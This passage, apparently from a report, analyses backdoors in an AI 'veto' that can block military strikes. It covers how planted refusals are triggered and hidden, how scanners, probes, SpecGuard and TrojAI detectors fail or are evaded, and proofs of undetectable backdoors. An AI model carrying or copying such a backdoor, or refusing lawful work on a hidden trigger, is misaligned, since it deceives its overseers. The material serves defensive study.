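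A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner ranks candidate triggers by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the planted response is fixed, and is untested on models that process images. It therefore can't yet be relied on to check a model that interprets images from a weapon's camera.

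*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the scanner would find less exact triggers. Its test model had a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so this tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full tool.

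Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on planted refusals. It handles fixed responses best, and a stock warning about a clinic would be one, but there would be three problems. A veto that answers only "allow" or "block" is always predictable, so a further drop in randomness reveals little. Ordinary questions wouldn't activate a backdoor that responds only to strikes, so engineers would have to supply strike proposals instead. Words like "hospital" also turn "allow" into "block" in an untampered veto, so the scanner might return a long list of them, and someone who knows targeting would have to pick out the one that doesn't belong.

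### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Matsuoka describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that a randomly chosen triggered case had a more than 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger, but Matsuoka cautions that other model families, or a backdoor trained to evade the probe, may not show the same signal.

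A probe for misbehaviour may be poor at detecting planted blocks, because a veto is sometimes supposed to answer "do not strike". Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used a probe that separates aligned from misaligned behaviour to push a model's activations away from the misaligned side. This made a backdoor that produced harmful answers 44 percent less successful, but one that produced refusals only 4 percent less successful.

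They had much better results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked features that changed in several other backdoors and tested them on the planted refusals. Suppressing one of these features stopped the refusals completely. Planted refusals therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms with other backdoors, which makes detection more plausible. In a strike veto, however, suppressing that feature might also stop legitimate blocks, so engineers would have to check for this before using it as a repair.

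A feature that reveals a trigger also may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

Most of these methods need some examples in which the backdoor was active, but a small share may be enough. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Norway's defence research establishment, backdoored a small network that detects computer intrusions. They measured how much each input feature contributed to each decision, grouped similar decisions, and looked for a group that relied unusually heavily on one feature. This method could find the backdoor when only 1 percent of the samples contained the trigger.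 The eight blocked strikes in a log of 1,000 are close to that share, at 0.8 percent. But the network had only about 10,500 weights, and a person still had to judge whether the reliance on that feature came from a backdoor or an innocent bias.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for a backdoor at the moment it activates. They use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small "draft" model proposes the next few word fragments and the main model accepts or rejects each one. If the main model gives each possible fragment a probability p and the draft gives it q, the chance of acceptance is

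Σ min(p, q)

where the sum runs over all possible fragments. The result is 1 when the two models agree completely and falls as they diverge.

Suppose a veto answers "allow" or "block", and a clean draft model gives "allow" a probability of 80 percent. If the main model gives it 90 percent, the chance that the draft's answer is accepted is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a trigger raises the main model's probability of "block" to 98 percent, that chance falls to 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22. For a strike beside a hospital, the draft model might give both answers equal probability, and the chance would fall only to 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, a much weaker signal. A one-word answer also gives the monitor only one acceptance or rejection, so SpecGuard would work better on a veto that writes out its reasons.

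In the main tests, SpecGuard's AUROC ranged from 93 to 97 percent across four backdoors. When set to catch 95 percent of triggered responses, it also flagged 3.3 to 9.7 percent of clean ones. If eight of 1,000 strikes targeted the missile brigade, officers would get seven or eight correct alarms and 33 to 96 false ones. They could check that many, but they might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

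Wen and colleagues report several failures:

- When the backdoor promoted a brand in otherwise normal conversation, AUROC fell to 57 percent. The planted text was too close to what a clean model would write.
- An attacker who knew the draft model trained a backdoor that worked 92 percent of the time and left AUROC at 56 percent. Wen and colleagues stress that hiding the backdoor further made it much weaker, but a 92 percent block rate would already protect a brigade well.
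- When the draft had the same backdoor, the two models agreed more than usual, so a monitor that looked only for disagreement missed the attack. Watching for unusual agreement as well restored most of the detection.
- Averaging over many responses helped against frequent attacks but could hide a single activation completely.

The draft model could easily end up with the same backdoor by accident if a force trained both models on the same poisoned archive. None of the study's planted responses was a refusal, and a believable warning about a clinic might look as ordinary as the brand promotion did.

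### The conclusions of TrojAI

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main approaches to finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the trigger. It needs much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

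Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and many were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they have so many possible triggers, and says that no method is yet certain to remove a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance.

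The teams also kept finding "natural trojans" in clean models. These accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, caused false alarms. A veto with such a shortcut could fail the same inspection as one an enemy had tampered with. An inspector might be unable to tell which it was, although either fault would be worth fixing.

An attacker may also escape detection by accepting a less reliable backdoor. In one round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models, some with weaker triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. An earlier round with question-answering models showed only a small decline, so the effect isn't consistent. But an attacker content to stop three strikes in four has some reason to prefer a weaker backdoor.

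### Which methods have faced planted refusals

*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a collection of standard tests, found that defences worked better against planted refusals than against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to the refusals usually being one stock phrase, which ties the trigger firmly to a single output, and warn that good results on them may create a false sense of security. A planted block that named a different, believable building each time would not have that weakness.

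Fixed rules offer little help either, because a veto's rules always allow it to block. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, backdoored systems in which a neural network recognises objects and a logical program draws the conclusion. The program stopped a backdoor when the attacker's chosen answer broke its rules, but offered little protection when the rules allowed that answer.

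In the table, the entries on obstacles are inferences, since nobody has tried any of these methods on a strike veto.

| Method | Tested on planted refusals? | Main obstacle for a strike veto |
|---|---|---|
| Paired cases | Yes, in effect: *Rapid Poison* put the same questions in two formats | Testers must think of the right detail to change |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | Legitimate words such as "hospital" also cause a block |
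| Activation features | Yes, in language models | Engineers need examples of the backdoor in action |
| SpecGuard | No | The draft may also expect a block |

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are hidden mathematically, so better tests would not expose them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations.

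In one, testers can submit inputs to the model but can't look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time. The method works with any model, but an inspector who could read the model might notice the added check.

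In the other, testers have the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. The proof covers only certain training methods, which pass the input through a layer of random numbers before learning from it. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look genuine to anyone without the secret, provided that a particular mathematical problem can't be solved efficiently.

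The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The signature also has to reach the model intact. An attacker might manage that with a digital report, but is very unlikely to with paint on a launcher filmed by a drone in the rain. A backdoor triggered by a brigade's name has no secret key, so a tester who thinks to try the name will find it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) further narrows where the theorem applies. If the attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, the backdoor works only when ordinary training on those examples can learn the trigger condition. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so a condition too hard for the defender to learn wouldn't work as a trigger.

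Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result doesn't apply to a supplier who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the randomness of training. It also depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger. The *Rapid Poison* attack used about 60 poisoned examples. A force that has seen eight suspicious blocks has only eight examples, which may or may not be enough.

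### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem limits detection, but a defender can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In early experiments, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later results are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored three coding models so that a trigger made them send out a file of passwords. The trigger always worked at first, but after 3,000 steps of ordinary training on clean examples it worked in 7, 8 and 20 percent of cases in the three models. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, then barely changed those rates.

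A backdoor that worked 7 percent of the time would give a missile brigade little protection. But when Zhan and colleagues prepared one of the models to resist later training, the trigger still worked in 76 percent of cases after that training. Backdoors lasted longer when they were strong at the start and when learning them changed the weights in a similar direction to the clean training. The second condition is worrying for a veto because its clean training includes many examples of blocking. A planted block might therefore survive better than a planted command to send out passwords, though nobody has tested this.

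Other training methods target backdoors directly. Matsuoka notes that one method, training a model against disturbances to its activations, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger in an already backdoored model. They then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor would disappear too.

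Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. After the team trained the second one away, the original worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The triggers included places and languages. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two places, the original backdoor never survived intact, although its trigger sometimes set off the defenders' planted action instead. A defender who guessed that an attacker had used a place name could therefore improve the odds of erasing the backdoor without knowing which place.

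All of these experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the planted actions were ones such as deleting files and transferring money, not refusals. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's activations after the behaviour had disappeared. A force that treated its veto this way could check that the veto still recognised real clinics, but without knowing the trigger it could not check that the backdoor was gone.

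## How can a veto be designed so that tampering does less harm?

No test can yet guarantee that a veto has no backdoor, so designers have to plan for a tampered one entering service. They can limit what the veto can block, make its mistakes easier to see, and give officers a safe way to continue without it. Each measure has a drawback, usually delay or less protection for civilians. Nobody has published a trial of any of these measures on a strike veto.

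### Fewer rules and checkable reasons

A narrow veto, such as MinAI, blocks strikes only for a few fixed reasons. Testers can examine a short list of reasons more thoroughly, and a planted block has to use one of them. A tampered veto could still falsely report a clinic, but it could not stop a strike by citing a vague "elevated risk". The drawback is that a narrow veto does not protect civilians who are not covered by a protective symbol or list.

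Galliott and Scholz note that putting even a narrow check such as MinAI into a weapon would require a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which also covers existing weapons after a change that alters their function. So a force that retrained its veto to remove a suspected backdoor might have to repeat part of that review.

Designers can also require evidence for every block, such as a building's coordinates and the list entry or picture that the veto relied on. The picture should travel from the sensor to the screen without passing through the checking software, or an attacker could falsify it too, as Stuxnet's makers did with sensor readings. Requiring evidence works better for objects such as buildings than for a judgement that civilian harm would be excessive, or for a family the sensor can barely see behind a tree line. If officers ignored every block that lacked a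 clear picture, the veto would not protect that family.

A block could also go automatically to a second officer who did not order the strike and can check the site through another sensor. That officer might catch a planted block that the first accepted, or an unlawful strike that the first wanted to carry out anyway. But a launcher may leave within minutes, so someone has to decide in advance what happens if the second officer doesn't answer. Letting the block stand helps the attacker whenever the headquarters is overloaded, while letting the strike go ahead endangers civilians if the block was correct. There may be even less time for such reviews in the future. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them.

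The Pentagon already handles some human refusals in a similar way. Under a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, anyone who rejects a request to use counter-drone weapons must sign an explanation and send it to a separate task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Every approval hurdle must also have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeal. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) The memo covers permission to field and use equipment, not single shots, and its 30-day limit is too long for a strike, but a veto could use the same arrangement with a limit of a few minutes. Because the memo puts the paperwork on the person who refuses, the same rule for a strike veto would make planted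 blocks harder to sustain but would also discourage officers from upholding legitimate ones.

### Two votes out of three

A force could use three vetoes from different developers and stop a strike only when at least two of them block it. Suppose each one wrongly blocks 4 percent of lawful strikes and catches 90 percent of unlawful ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The chance that the trio wrongly blocks a lawful strike is

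3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.005

and the chance that it catches an unlawful one is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.97

The trio is therefore better than a single veto on both counts. If an attacker has made one of the three block every strike on the missile brigade, a lawful strike on the brigade stops only if at least one of the other two blocks it by mistake. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96², or about 8 percent. If there were only one veto, the same tampering would stop nearly every such strike.

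The voting rule matters as much as the number of vetoes:

| Rule | Lawful strikes wrongly blocked | Unlawful strikes caught | Lawful strikes on the brigade blocked if one veto is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single veto | 4% | 90% | Nearly all |
| Any one of three can block | 11.5% | 99.9% | Nearly all |
| Two of three must agree | 0.5% | 97% | 8% |
| All three must agree | 0.006% | 73% | 0.2% |

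If any one of the three could block a strike, buying more vetoes would help the attacker. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of getting into each supplier would have a 27 percent chance of getting into at least one of three, but only a 2.8 percent chance of getting into at least two.

Voting would also help to expose the tampered veto, which would cast the only vote to block in about seven of eight lawful strikes on the brigade. An untampered veto would do so in less than 4 percent of lawful strikes. Engineers who reviewed these lone votes could find the fault even though most of the strikes had gone ahead.

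Using three models requires three development programmes and three sets of updates to secure. A small missile may also lack the computing power to run all three.

### Shared parts and shared mistakes

The protection disappears if all three developers start from the same tampered base model and the backdoor survives in each product, because all three vetoes will then block the same strikes. A fictitious clinic on a no-strike list shared by all three vetoes would have the same effect.

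A buyer may not be able to tell which models have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. For two Llama models with a known common base, the figure was 97 percent.

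Models without an obvious link also make similar mistakes. The average pair gave the same answer to about 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong, whereas choosing wrong answers at random would produce 33 percent agreement. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers. These figures don't translate directly to a veto, which answers only "allow" or "block", so two vetoes that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for vetoes is how often both are wrong about the same strike.

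*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

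Experiments with voting have had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. Voting did better in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, done long before language models, in which programs that people had written separately still failed together.

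If half of each veto's errors had causes that affect all three at once, such as snow on the ground, the trio would wrongly block about 2.1 percent of lawful strikes instead of 0.5 percent, and catch about 94 percent of unlawful ones instead of 97 percent. It would still protect against an attacker who had tampered with only one veto. In that case, it would block a lawful strike on the brigade about 6 percent of the time, slightly less than before, because the two untampered vetoes would make more of their mistakes on the same strikes. A shared backdoor, however, would remove the trio's protection against tampering.

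Buying from several companies is sensible but doesn't guarantee that their models are independent. In its June memorandum, the White House criticised dependence on single vendors and told agencies to adopt models from several more quickly. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, so full independence isn't achievable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how closely the models' errors match, and repeating the test after every update. This test would miss a shared backdoor that stayed dormant while it ran, so a force also needs to know which base models, datasets and lists each supplier used.

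One form of voting provably limits how much poisoned data can change the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. An added example enters only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 5,000 drone images are split into 50 slices of 100, and the 50 models vote 46 to 4 to allow a strike. Twenty poisoned images could change at most 20 votes, so the models would still allow the strike by at least 26 to 24.

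The guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that methods of this kind assume the attacker controls only a small number of examples. The *Rapid Poison* attack used about 60, three times as many as the vote in this example is guaranteed to withstand. Each model would also learn from only 100 images, which would probably make it much worse at recognising real ambulances. The guarantee does not hold if all 50 models start from one tampered base model.

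### An easy override or a hard one

The easier it is for officers to dismiss a warning, the less often a planted block holds, but the more likely an unlawful strike is to go through. The table assumes that the veto catches 90 percent of unlawful strikes before any override, and that its backdoor blocks every strike on the brigade. The override rates are invented.

| Override | False vetoes overridden | Correct blocks overridden | Planted blocks that hold | Unlawful strikes stopped |
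|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with no evidence to check | 80% | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Hard, with no evidence to check | 5% | 5% | 95% | 86% |
| Second officer checks the evidence | 80% | 10% | 20% | 81% |

In the first two rows, officers can't tell a false veto from a correct block, so making overrides easier or harder only exchanges one kind of failure for the other. The results are better in the last row because officers can tell the two apart. That row probably overstates how well they would spot planted blocks, since an attacker would try to make the false reason hard to check.

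Supporters of an easy override can point out that the June memorandum keeps commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it places accountability within the chain of command. It is hard to hold officers responsible for a decision that a machine prevents them from making. Ordinary errors are another reason to allow an easy override. If 10 of 1,000 proposed strikes are unlawful, a single untampered veto with the rates above will block about 40 lawful strikes and nine unlawful ones. About four out of five blocks will be wrong, and each mistaken block may spare a weapon that later kills soldiers.

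People who want the veto to be hard to override worry about the same numbers. Officers who learn that most warnings are false may dismiss all of them, including the nine correct ones. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike on the school in Minab. An enemy may also have altered the targeting software that proposes strikes, rather than the veto. In a letter about the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons policy, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, since US forces might lose access to bases or airspace as a result. A veto could stop such a strike, but only if one hurried officer can't dismiss it alone.

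Using three vetoes instead of one makes it easier to accept a rule that the commander must justify each override. If their errors were independent, the three together would block about five of the lawful strikes and almost all 10 unlawful ones, so roughly two thirds of their blocks would be correct. The commander would then lose far fewer lawful strikes because of the rule.

Logging every override deters careless ones and gives investigators cases to examine, but it also makes officers more reluctant to override a planted block. A force could reduce that reluctance by also requiring officers to sign when they accept a block.

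A missile with no radio link is harder to override. MinAI's design partly solves this, because it ignores protected sites that targeting staff already know about. After one abort, staff could check the site, record the reported clinic as known, and launch again. A tampered model might then falsely report a different clinic, but a second false report would look much more suspicious than the first.

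### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, has provisions that support both sides. Three provisions in the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), favour an override. It requires designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", it requires clear procedures to switch system functions on and off, and it includes the principle that people must be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

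Other provisions favour a check that can stop a weapon. If a weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This would permit both a binding abort and a block that goes to a second officer. The directive requires neither type of veto and sets no standard for overriding one. It also doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found this misreading even among military leaders.

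The directive treats supply-chain infiltration as a possible cause of failure and calls for protection against tampering. A planted block would count as a failure because the system would no longer work as intended. But the directive's instruction to minimise failures means reducing the risk of striking the wrong people or objects to an acceptable level. The directive states that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so a veto that blocked everything would not satisfy it. However, it sets no limit on how many lawful strikes a safety check may block by mistake.

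It applies only to weapon systems, so it would probably cover an abort on board a missile but not a planning aid such as Palantir's Collateral Concern Check. Most of today's working checks are planning aids.

The White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

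### Suspected tampering in the middle of an operation

The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, analysing and recovering from attacks on AI systems, but it gives a unit in the field no procedure to follow. A reasonable one would have four parts:

1. Preserve the evidence. Staff should save the blocked strike's images and reports, the model file, the no-strike list, the settings and the logs before they restart or update anything. After the first Triton shutdown, cutting the power erased the controller's memory, along with any sign of an attack.
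2. Switch to a trusted fallback. This could be a simple search of an older, signed copy of the no-strike list, with a person looking at current images. It should share no model or update channel with the suspect veto.
3. Keep human legal review in place. Suspicion about the veto doesn't make the blocked strike lawful, and the clinic may be real.
4. Recheck earlier decisions. Reviewers should start with blocks on similar targets, then look at strikes that the veto allowed, in case the attacker changed those decisions too. They should treat a previously blocked target as a new proposal, because civilians may have moved into the area.

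The unit also has to warn other units that use the same model. Returning to the previous version may not help, since it could contain the same backdoor. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software. That ability would speed up a repair once they knew what to fix. The Pentagon's new software rules may help them trace the cause. According to MeriTalk, the rules require records of models and datasets, which go into a package of evidence for each piece of software.

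A unit with three vetoes can withdraw the suspect one and keep the other two. If either can block a strike, they will wrongly stop 7.8 percent of lawful strikes and catch 99 percent of unlawful ones. If both must agree to block, they will stop only 0.16 percent of lawful strikes but catch 81 percent of unlawful ones. The unit could instead follow the two vetoes when they agree and send disagreements to a lawyer, who would review about 78 of every 1,000 proposed strikes at the assumed rates.

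A fallback is slower and usually less capable, and it works only if people remember how to use it. Galliott and Scholz warn that once operators rely on more complex AI, their own moral decision-making skills may decline, which may make it hard for forces to return to earlier systems. Regular exercises without the veto would reduce that danger. An enemy who knew about the fallback might also try to trigger it, hoping the slower check would delay more strikes.

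All this depends on someone noticing the problem. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### False charges of tampering

A commander who finds a working veto inconvenient could claim that an enemy has tampered with it. The claim would be hard to disprove, because no test can show that a model has no backdoor. If the force then removed the veto without replacing it, civilians would lose its protection.

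The US government has already used the language of sabotage against Anthropic, which had set its limits openly, by labeling it a "supply chain risk." AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that the label was meant to guard against foreign adversaries. That dispute did not involve a strike veto, but the White House has since told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, which bars suppliers from being able to prevent the use of military AI. A company whose honest veto blocked too many strikes might fear that an official would call it sabotage.

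An enemy could also start a rumour that the veto has a backdoor, which would be far easier than planting one. Claims of a kill switch in the F-35 spread through Europe without evidence. If the rumour led the force to switch the veto off and it then bombed a hospital, the enemy could gain more from the public reaction than from saving a few launchers.

A single wrongful block should never be enough to support a charge of tampering, because an untampered veto that wrongly blocks 4 percent of lawful strikes has an 87 percent chance of blocking at least one in a set of 50. Investigators should look for evidence that ordinary error doesn't explain, such as a block that disappears when they change only the brigade's name. They should report to neither the supplier nor the commander whose strikes the veto blocked.

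While they work, the force could suspend the veto only for the targets in question, until a fixed date, and use the fallback instead. That would protect most civilians if the charge was false and limit the damage if it was true. Someone who sincerely suspects sabotage has little reason to object to a clean replacement, so a demand to remove the veto without replacing it should arouse suspicion.

Independent investigators may be hard to find. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.
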